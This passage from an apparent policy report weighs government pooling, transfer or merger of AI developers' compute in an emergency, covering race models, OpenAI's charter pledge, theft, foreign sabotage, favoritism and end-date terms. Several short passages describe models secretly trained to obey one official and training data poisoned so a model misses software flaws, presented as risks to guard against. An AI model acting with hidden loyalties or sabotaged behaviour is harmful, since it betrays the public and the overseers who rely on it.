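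He imagined something like the Defense Department's relationship with Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture among cloud companies, AI developers and the government, which the companies would join more or less voluntarily. He did not expect soldiers to seize laboratories. In this report's terms, he was describing a joint project that might become a merger.

His argument is strongest on security, where the government has abilities that companies lack. It is weaker on why there should be only one project. A government that can protect one developer's weights might be able to protect those of two or three, and it already sets security rules for many separate weapons makers.

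### Forethought's doubts

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes instead that centralizing is probably harmful on balance, though nobody should be confident either way.

A single project would end the race among Western developers. But companies can also compete to look safer, by publishing safety research and examining each other's systems, and regulation can limit the worst effects of a race. The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Combining compute might give the United States a longer lead, and therefore more time to pause near the end. But it might also lead China to combine its own projects, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. Stopping a project founded to beat China would also be politically hard, even if there were time to do so.

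A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier. Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but leaves open whether thieves would succeed less often. A very large project could be easier to enter than several small ones because larger projects have more people and buildings.

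Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. No equally expert rival could expose its misconduct, and its customers would have no other supplier. The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, or bar it from political lobbying. Forethought considers such rules fragile because the people in charge can reverse them, whereas competing companies share access to survive.

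A serious argument for merging companies is that it leaves fewer projects. If each project that builds a very powerful system might build a dangerous one, every additional project adds another chance of disaster, however well the others behave. More projects also mean more people who know the secrets. Some people also favor a merger because they think it would greatly slow progress. They may be right about the delay, but a government that merges companies to win a race is unlikely to accept it.

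A later Forethought note, *An international project to develop AGI*, considers a project run jointly by several countries and includes a draft treaty. Such a project might worry excluded countries less than a purely American one, but governments could hardly negotiate it during an emergency.

### Control without ownership

Researchers at Convergence Analysis, an AI policy group, argued in 2024 that "soft nationalization" was more likely than what either side of this debate pictured. The government would gain control step by step through contracts, inspections, security clearances, board seats and limits on compute, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. They expected this partly because private investment in AI exceeded $1 trillion, the laboratories were closely tied to companies such as Google and Microsoft, and officials would fear damaging the American lead. They also thought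 the government could get most of what it wanted more easily without full ownership.

The events of 2026 fit the prediction of soft nationalization fairly well. The White House reportedly asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, partly because it doubted that the company had enough compute to serve both more customers and the government. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* treats the request as control over who may use a model, though the government owned nothing. But the term is too broad. If ordinary contracts and inspections count as soft nationalization, almost any government involvement confirms the theory. Aschenbrenner forecast a national project for 2027 or 2028, so its absence in 2026 does not refute him.

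The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also treats the word "nationalization" as unhelpful, and instead considers what would convince a government that a laboratory is too important to stay private. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) summarizes a commentary that places Anthropic's position closer to the Intel deal than to a Manhattan Project. The commentary describes complete government control as a remote possibility that would most resemble the ban on private nuclear weapons work.

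In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that rivals would probably try to sabotage an American Manhattan Project for AI. Sabotage would be easier against a merged project on a few large sites than against a pool spread over many. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into public laboratories if investors abandon them. The proposal is not about winning a race, but a merger by law would be easiest in that situation, because the owners of a failing developer, like those of Penn Central, would have much less to lose.

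### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the argument for fewer teams mathematically. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

- Each of *n* teams has a random ability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
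- Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and everyone then gets 0.
- If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*.

The number *e* measures the teams' enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind losing to a careful rival, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

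Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, not even its own, and that all start at the same level of safety, *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by *esd*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it won, which lowers its expected payoff by *d*/*n*. The two effects are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), and no team then has a reason to change its safety level. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

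When each team knows only its own ability, its equilibrium safety level is *s* = *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. When every team knows all the teams' abilities, only the leader's margin over the second team matters, because the second team can overtake only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than that margin. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to the margin divided by *e*, again capped at 1.

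The table shows the average chance of disaster when *μ* and *e* are both 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | All abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 3 | 67 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| 5 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |

More teams make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge, because a team that learns it is behind has a reason to take more risks. The last two columns match only because enmity is at its maximum. Adding a team sometimes lowers the risk, though. If *e* is 0.1 and each team knows only its own ability, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from about 39 to 37.5 percent, because the best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two and can be more cautious.

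### What the model implies for a merger

Merging every team into one removes all risk in this model only because of two assumptions, that a lone team has no reason to cut corners and that a team that takes every precaution cannot fail. Nobody knows how to make a real AI project that safe.

The United States also cannot merge China's developers into its own. Suppose there are five American teams and one Chinese team, *μ* is 1, enmity (*e*) is 0.5, and no team knows its own or any other team's ability. The chance of disaster is then 67 percent. Merging the five American teams reduces it to zero if nothing else changes, but only to 50 percent if the merger alarms China and enmity rises to 1. The benefit depends heavily on how the remaining rival reacts, which is also Forethought's main uncertainty about racing.

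In the formula for teams without knowledge, the number of teams (*n*) and the enmity between them (*e*) appear only as a product, so halving the enmity has the same benefit as halving the number of teams. Companies could reduce enmity without merging by agreeing in a contract to share the profits from a breakthrough, because each would then care less about who made it.

Transferring compute to the leader can reduce the risk of disaster, while a shared pool can increase it. With public abilities and an enmity of 1, a leader with a margin of 0.2 runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If a transfer doubles that margin, the risk falls to 60 percent. If a pool helps the second team catch up and halves the margin, the risk rises to 90 percent. A pool would also show each company how able the others are. These are reasons to use a pool for defensive work or for running existing models, and to be careful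 about letting companies use it to race each other.

The model omits many factors that would matter in practice. Teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. They cannot share safety research, so a merger neither benefits from combining experts nor suffers from having fewer independent checks. No regulator can set a minimum level of safety, and nothing can go wrong before the race ends. The model also leaves out how the winner uses its power, unless that is included in *e*. It explains well why rivals might cut corners on safety, but its percentages are not estimates of real danger.

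### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI has promised to do voluntarily what a transfer would force it to do. Its 2018 charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and the details would be worked out case by case.

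The pledge was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in mid-August 2026. But Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 contain no such promise and that the company will no longer step aside. Altman wrote the same month that the answer to the lure of AGI was to share the technology widely "and for no one to have the ring". A government therefore should not plan on OpenAI keeping the pledge.

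OpenAI's promise to stop competing was never easy to enforce. OpenAI would decide for itself whether Anthropic or Google was safety-conscious enough and close enough to AGI, and it has a strong commercial incentive to say no. The Sherman Act also forbids the kind of agreement in which one rival promises another that it will stop competing. If OpenAI ever wanted to keep the promise, it would be wise to use section 708.

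### Conditions that favor each arrangement

A shared pool suits an emergency in which the models already exist and the work is easy to divide, such as repairing software during a cyberattack. It is the best starting point when officials do not know how long the emergency will last, because they can extend or dissolve the pool. It is a poor choice for one large training run because of the losses from combining clusters.

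A joint project makes more sense when the country needs a new model for a specific public purpose and no company has all the expertise. The companies have to agree in advance on who owns the result and what borrowed staff may take back to their employers. The project also needs an end date, because after a year or two the staff would in practice be the project's employees rather than their companies'.

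The case for a transfer depends on conditions that seldom occur together. One developer must lead by more than the time it takes to move the machines. Its rivals must have compatible chips and accept the terms, since a lawsuit could outlast the emergency. Officials also need good evidence that the leader will use its larger lead for safety work. If two companies are nearly level, a joint project would avoid the risk of giving the computing power to the wrong one.

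A full merger is reasonable only if the need will last for years and a looser arrangement has already failed. The companies should be willing or bankrupt, and Congress should have passed a law that sets compensation, oversight and a way to break up the merged company. In a 90-day emergency, the companies would still be negotiating the terms when the emergency ended.

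## What can go wrong, how to limit it, and how to end the measures

A 90-day pool is far less drastic than a merger, but it can still do harm that outlasts the emergency. Some of that harm is much easier to prevent. Good rules and a few drills can keep hospitals connected, for example. It is harder to prevent harm that depends on what China's leaders think the pool is for, because no American rule can determine that.

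### Political misuse

Anyone who seizes power illegally normally needs soldiers and civil servants to carry out orders, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper for Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing their work. Leaders could deploy AI systems that obey them personally. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person, or a small group could have sole access to the best systems for hacking, planning and weapons design.

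A transfer or merger would increase the danger of sole access the most, because it would remove competitors whose models could help other institutions resist. A shared pool keeps those competitors, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting secret jobs run on it. Suppose the government runs 200,000 accelerators for cyberdefense, and a presidential aide diverts 2 percent of them to search the opposition's private messages. The rest would still be working on cyberdefense, and the electricity bill would look normal.

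Nobody is known to have carried out a coup with AI, so the paper's case rests on reasoning about future systems. The evidence that emergency resources end up being used for other things is firmer. In 2020 Congress gave the Pentagon $1 billion under the DPA to respond to the pandemic. That September, the *Washington Post* reported that much of the money had gone to defense contractors for things like jet engine parts and body armor. The Pentagon answered that it had kept Congress informed and that the pandemic had hurt those suppliers too. Both points may be fair, but the money's purpose was broad enough that officials could spend it on things few people would have expected.

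Defenders of emergency powers can point out that a president already commands the armed forces, and that Truman returned the steel mills when he lost in court. They can add that leaving the most capable AI systems to a few chief executives is also dangerous. Davidson and his co-authors share that last concern, and also consider coups by the heads of AI companies. But this danger is a reason to put controls on both presidents and executives, and it does little to support transferring power from executives to a president.

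Powers also outlast the president who wanted them, so people who want a broad power over compute should consider how their opponents might use it. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, jokes that a "truly socialist president" should read the DPA carefully.

The first sign of misuse might be a request for a model that takes orders from one named official, or for some jobs to run without logs. The pool should keep a record of every job, including classified ones, and send the records to an inspector whom the agency running the pool cannot dismiss. Two agencies should have to approve any new type of work, and the models should refuse plainly illegal orders, whoever gives them.

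### Theft and sabotage

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of the whole training run. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a current American model if it wanted to (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who disagree with them about much else, call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

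Pooling can make this worse by putting the same model in more places. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious break-in during the 90 days. If all three hold a copy, the chance that someone steals the model is 27 percent. A single guarded project has fewer copies to protect, but one successful break-in could expose everything.

Supporters of a national project promise military-grade security, which is a good answer for a project lasting several years but less convincing for a 90-day pool. High-level security clearances often take months, so many engineers would have to start with temporary access.

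The simplest safeguard is for Company A to keep its model's weights on its own machines and answer requests from the other companies. Where another site must hold a copy, the operator can limit how fast data leaves the building. At 10 megabits per second, copying out the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take about 18 days, but the connection could still carry roughly 200,000 words of answers a second. A busy site would need a higher limit, which would make copying faster. Neither safeguard stops an insider from copying the weights onto a storage drive, so copying them should also require two people.

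Sabotage may be harder to notice than theft. A saboteur could alter training data so that a model misses one kind of software weakness, and the model might still do well on ordinary tests. Engineers should be suspicious if the same job gives different results at different sites, or if one site keeps having unexplained faults. They should keep clean copies of the software and of earlier versions of the model so they can restore them.

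### Hospitals, banks and other customers

On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia disrupted banks, payment apps and government websites in several countries for much of the day. Amazon's engineers were trying to restore service as fast as they could, whereas under a compulsory order they would be deliberately taking capacity away.

The comparison overstates the danger in one respect. Patient records and bank payments run mostly on ordinary processors, which an order for accelerators would not take. The order would probably disrupt newer services, such as software that reads medical scans, flags card fraud or writes up doctors' notes. A hospital that has cut its clerical staff because of such software may not be able to return to its old way of working within a week.

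Officials who favor an order can answer that the emergency itself may threaten these customers. If attackers are inside a hospital's network, it could be better to take machines from the hospital's transcription service and use them to repair its software. Officials can also take machines first from less critical work, such as ad ranking. This reply is strong if someone knows which computing jobs are critical before the order goes out.

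Commerce's regulation does not rank displaced customers, so the order should do so. It could list protected functions, give everyone else at least 48 hours' notice where possible, and let a provider take machines back without permission if a protected service starts to fail. Waiting times and failed requests usually rise before a service stops, so providers should report both daily for protected services.

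### Investment and staff

A company can't easily reverse its investment in a data center once it is built, so a government is tempted to pay too little for using it. Investors know this and may build less. Suppose investors expect a $10 billion data center to earn $1.2 billion a year, or 12 percent, and require at least 10 percent. An emergency order would cause them $1.5 billion in uncompensated losses. If they see a 5 percent chance of such an order each year, their expected return falls to 11.25 percent and they still build, but a 20 percent chance lowers it to 9 percent, which is too low for them to invest.

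On these numbers, a rare order in a real emergency does little harm to investment. Frequent orders, or threats in ordinary disputes like the one with Anthropic, could do more harm. The rules may also discourage companies from sharing computing power, because a company can normally reject a rated order for machines it uses only for itself. A developer with spare capacity might leave it idle rather than rent it out and lose that protection.

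War can raise investment when officials offer long contracts, as it did in aircraft plants during World War II, but a short compulsory pool offers none. Investors would probably show their concern early by charging higher interest on loans or adding clauses about government orders. The government could reassure them by publishing its payment formula before any emergency.

Staff can leave faster than investors, and the DPA cannot force them to stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days. But staff protests do not always lead to mass resignations. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone video, but only about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google still let the contract expire.

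In a clear emergency, such as an attack on hospitals, many engineers would probably volunteer. An order to train an AI weapon for a disputed purpose might make most of them quit. The first signs would be good engineers declining assignments or asking for transfers. The pool should use volunteers, let them refuse particular jobs and guarantee their old positions, so that it is also easier to disband.

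### Favoritism among companies

An official who decides which developers lose their machines could trade those decisions for favors. Exemptions are even easier to trade because few outsiders notice them. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas, examined companies' requests to the first Trump administration for exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods. It found that companies with ties to Republicans were more likely to get exemptions, and companies that had supported Democrats were less likely to. The study cannot establish any particular official's motives, but a pool would need a very similar exemption process.

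Critics also object to the DPA itself. Grabow, for example, complains about subsidies for favored industries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), published less than two weeks before the midterm elections, highlighted new money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. This funding is weaker evidence of favoritism, because Republicans tend to back gas projects and an administration that wants more gas would fund many of them anyway.

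Officials are supposed to choose the most capable company, and the War Production Board was right to pass over most would-be penicillin makers. But a good choice can be hard to tell from a corrupt one, especially if the people choosing are industry executives on loan to the government. Warning signs include exemptions granted after private meetings without written reasons, and a run of close decisions that all favor the same company.

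Officials should write their criteria before they know who will benefit, and publish each exemption with its reasons. Executives on loan to the government should take no part in decisions about their employers or their employers' rivals. These rules should be harder to waive than the Title III requirements that Trump waived for oil.

### How foreign governments might respond

The best-known warning about foreign reaction is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They considered a plan in which the United States uses the DPA to concentrate chips and researchers in a national project and reach superintelligence before China. They argue that it would invite sabotage:

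1. A country with sole control of superintelligence might be able to defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.
2. The rival could not rely on promises that the leader would use it peacefully.
3. Big data centers are easy to find and hard to defend.
4. A rival that thought the project was close to success would therefore try to stop it.

The rival might begin with spying and hidden tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on the project's power or cooling, and finally fire missiles at the data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The hope is that if every government expects sabotage, none will make a bid for dominance.

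Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments cannot reliably observe each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a usable line is the point at which a large fleet of AI systems takes over AI research with no human involvement. They expect the path from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also think the line need not be exact. American generals have never said precisely which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid.

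The next dispute is over whether a government would carry out its threat. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. An earlier commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), argues that a country has little reason to stop its project, because it loses the project whether it stops or a rival destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that repeated, growing interference would still slow the project and push it toward less risky methods.

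*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how long sabotage could work. As algorithms and chips improve, developers may no longer need huge data centers to make progress. If they also protect their projects well against hackers, missile strikes become the only way left to threaten them, and the danger of nuclear war rises.

An official considering a pool would still face some risk of sabotage even if the critics are right. They give good reasons to doubt that the fear of sabotage would prevent a national project, but they do not show that nobody would attempt sabotage, and a frightened government might do so even with poor odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

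*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why a race could be less stable than a nuclear standoff. Let *V* be what a country gains from a successful first strike, *π* the chance of success, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* the loss from trying at all. A strike is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. If *I* is 1 and *π* is 0.9, the gain has to exceed about 12 when *D* is 100 and about 112 when *D* is 1,000, so more destructive weapons make a strike less attractive.

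In the paper's model of an AI race, *D* does not affect a country's decision whether to wait, because its rival would go ahead anyway and leave it just as exposed to disaster. This result assumes that one side's restraint has no effect on the other. If China would slow down when it could see the United States slowing down, waiting would reduce the danger and *D* would matter again. The model therefore also supports letting rivals check what the machines are doing.

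Advocates of an American push reply that China will race whatever Washington does, and that a lead is the best protection. They may be right about China, but their argument is a much stronger case for a training project than for keeping a defensive pool secret. Repairing hospital software threatens nobody, but a data center looks the same in satellite images whether its machines are repairing software or training a weapon. Washington could announce the pool's size, purpose and end date, and keep it separate from any race to train a new model.

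Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation, but a government would be foolish to leave the model weights easy to steal. Protecting the weights from theft is probably less provocative than burying a data center under a mountain. Officials should treat more frequent attempts to enter the pool's networks, or a sudden merger of Chinese AI projects, as signs that their reassurances have failed.

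*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts less weight on winning the race to AGI. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against AI-enabled attacks, so that the country can survive the transition to AGI regardless of who leads. A reserve of compute for repairs would fit that strategy better than a transfer of compute to one developer.

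Allies may also object if an order cuts off foreign cloud customers. In April 2020 the Trump administration asked the manufacturer 3M to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. The company warned that other countries would retaliate and that Americans could end up with fewer masks. Within days the two sides agreed that 3M would keep exporting and would import 166.5 million respirators, mainly from China. Cutting off cloud customers would give allies a similar grievance and a reason to buy from other suppliers afterwards. Officials should warn allies before issuing the order and exempt their hospitals as well.

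### The cost of doing nothing

Governments also do harm when they act late. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* cites an April 2026 analysis which found that the United States might have used more than half its stock of four important munitions in the war with Iran. In June Trump invoked the section 708 power so that weapons makers could discuss shortages with each other. A Pentagon official said he had been working on this since around September, and Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* describes it as nine months in the making. Defense Secretary Hegseth denied that the stockpile was in crisis, and no agreement could have produced missiles immediately. Still, the companies were only starting to talk after nine months, which is three times the length of the 90-day pool.

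Developers who act alone waste effort even when they all want to help. Suppose hospitals use 1,000 programs that may contain a dangerous flaw, and each of three companies searches 400 of them, chosen at random. Together they carry out 1,200 searches, enough to cover every program, but on average they miss 216 because they search others two or three times. The companies could avoid this duplication by dividing the programs among themselves on a shared list, which would not require a compulsory order.

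Improvised orders can be worse than none, even when each is reasonable on its own, because officials may not know about each other's orders. A hospital that loses its service when one official clears Company A's machines may move to Company B, only for another official to clear B's machines the next day. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue for planning ahead because leaders seldom get to choose their crises. The attacks of September 11, for example, overturned President George W. Bush's plans to reduce American commitments abroad.

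Preparation is cheap by comparison. The first tier of the illustrative reserve, 80,000 accelerators, would cost about $36 million a year in standby fees and drills, and a further $134 million for 14 days of use. If a cyberattack cost the country $1 billion a day and the reserve reduced that by a fifth for 14 days, it would save about $2.7 billion after paying for the use of the machines. The annual cost would be worthwhile if such an attack were likely at least once every 75 years or so. The one-fifth reduction is a guess, and drills would give a better estimate.

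The harm caused by delay is therefore a good reason to have small reserves, lists of protected customers and draft orders. It is a much weaker reason for a permanent power to merge companies or move all their compute to a leading company, because those measures are slow anyway and carry the worst risks of misuse and foreign reaction.

### An end date that works

Emergency measures often last past their original end date. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends each declared emergency after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 40 years. The president only has to give notice to renew an emergency. Congress normally needs enough votes to override a veto if it wants to end one against the president's wishes.

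A compute order should work the other way, ending by itself unless officials can justify more time. They could apply these terms to the 90-day pool:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each company and an inspector record the machines, their condition and the customers using them. |
| 60 | The sponsoring department asks for an extension or confirms that it does not need one. |
| 75 | The pool stops accepting jobs that cannot finish by day 90. |
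| 90 | The order ends. |
| 104 | The companies have all their machines back. |
| 120 | Each participant certifies what it has deleted, and custodians hold whatever remains. |
| 180 | The government has paid every undisputed claim. |
| 270 | Auditors publish their report. |

A request for more time should contain new evidence, because the facts that justified the first 90 days may be out of date. The department should state which jobs remain, why ordinary contracts are not enough, and how many machines it can already release. The president might grant one extension of 45 days. Anything longer should require a vote in Congress.

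If the order ends on a fixed date, an attacker can read the date and wait for it to pass. The order could therefore let a job continue for up to 14 more days if stopping it would endanger lives and an inspector agrees within 24 hours. A general claim that the threat continues should not be enough for an extension.

### Returning machines and settling claims

Protected customers should get their capacity back first, then other displaced customers, then the company's own research. The agency deletes its data before it returns a machine. The owner then erases the machine again and checks its firmware, the built-in software that survives an ordinary erasure, because someone who used the machine during the emergency could have altered it. Owners should also change every password and close every network link that the pool created, since a thief could use a forgotten link long after the emergency.

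Claims go faster if the parties have agreed on the evidence. The record from day 1 shows which machines worked, and the job log shows who used them. The government could pay 75 percent of its own estimate within 30 days and let an arbitrator decide the rest. Section 706 sets the same percentage when an owner disputes the amount. Companies would have six months to file claims. Without these deadlines, the paperwork can take a very long time, as it did with the railroads.

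Some of those who suffer losses, such as a small company that bought computing hours from a displaced provider, would have no legal claim. Congress could set aside 1 percent of the pool's estimated $7.4 billion cost, or $74 million, for hardship payments.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would be a natural choice for the public audit. It should report how many computing hours each agency asked for, received and used, which companies got exemptions, which services failed and whether the work met its stated purpose. A classified annex could cover military jobs, but the totals should be public. The pool's operators should record use from the first day, because the 2020 computing consortium lacked good usage records.

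### What nobody can give back

Unlike an accelerator, a file can be returned while the borrower keeps a copy, and no inspection can prove that none remains. Inspectors can find a forbidden copy and destroy the keys to encrypted ones, but a deletion certificate is still only a promise that every copy is gone.

Deleting every shared file also doesn't erase what people learned from them. Suppose B learns from A that a $200 million series of experiments leads nowhere. B will never run those experiments, even if it deletes A's report. Engineers can also take what they learned to a competitor, and California, where several leading developers are based, generally voids contracts that would stop them from joining one.

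Models can absorb knowledge in much the same way. If C uses A's model to write practice answers and trains its own model on them, C's model may remain better even after A gets its weights back. To undo the gain, C would have to restore a version from before the emergency and lose its own later work too. Researchers have methods for removing particular material from a trained model, but none can yet guarantee that it is gone.

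The companies therefore have to do most of this work at the beginning. They should share a model's answers before its weights, and its weights before its training methods. If they must share secrets, they can agree on a price while both sides still need the deal. B might promise A half of what it saves by avoiding failed experiments, which is $100 million in this example. The savings would be hard to calculate exactly, but estimating them would be easier than going to court over what an engineer remembered.

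Borrowed weights and private data should be deleted by default. Job logs should be kept, because courts and auditors need them and section 708 participants must retain them for five years. If a dispute requires a copy of a model, custodians can keep it encrypted and offline, with the key split so that any three of five people can open it together. The five should come from different institutions.

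A jointly trained model needs its own rule for what happens to it afterward, agreed before training starts. The companies can delete it, give it to one company that pays the others, or license it to all of them. Deleting a model that finds flaws in hospital software would waste public money, but each additional copy increases the risk of theft. If the model has dangerous military capabilities, the government will probably insist on custody. Congress should then decide who may use it and when that custody ends. Otherwise, an emergency project could become permanent because nobody knew what to do with the model.

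### A checklist for judging an order

An order can fail some of these tests and still be lawful, but a company, judge or member of Congress who finds several weak answers has good reason to demand changes before pooling begins.

| Test | What to ask | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What particular job must the compute do? | "To maintain American leadership in AI" |
| Legal basis | Which section of which law allows this demand? | A general reference to national security |
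| Necessity | Why would a contract or a voluntary agreement not work in time? | Nobody asked the companies |
| Scope | Which machines, how many hours, and which customers stay protected? | "All available capacity" |
| Payment | Who pays, at what price and by when? | The parties will settle it afterwards |
| Oversight | Who outside the agency can see the job log and stop misuse? | The agency will review itself |
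| End date | When does the order end, and what happens to the data and weights? | "When conditions permit" |
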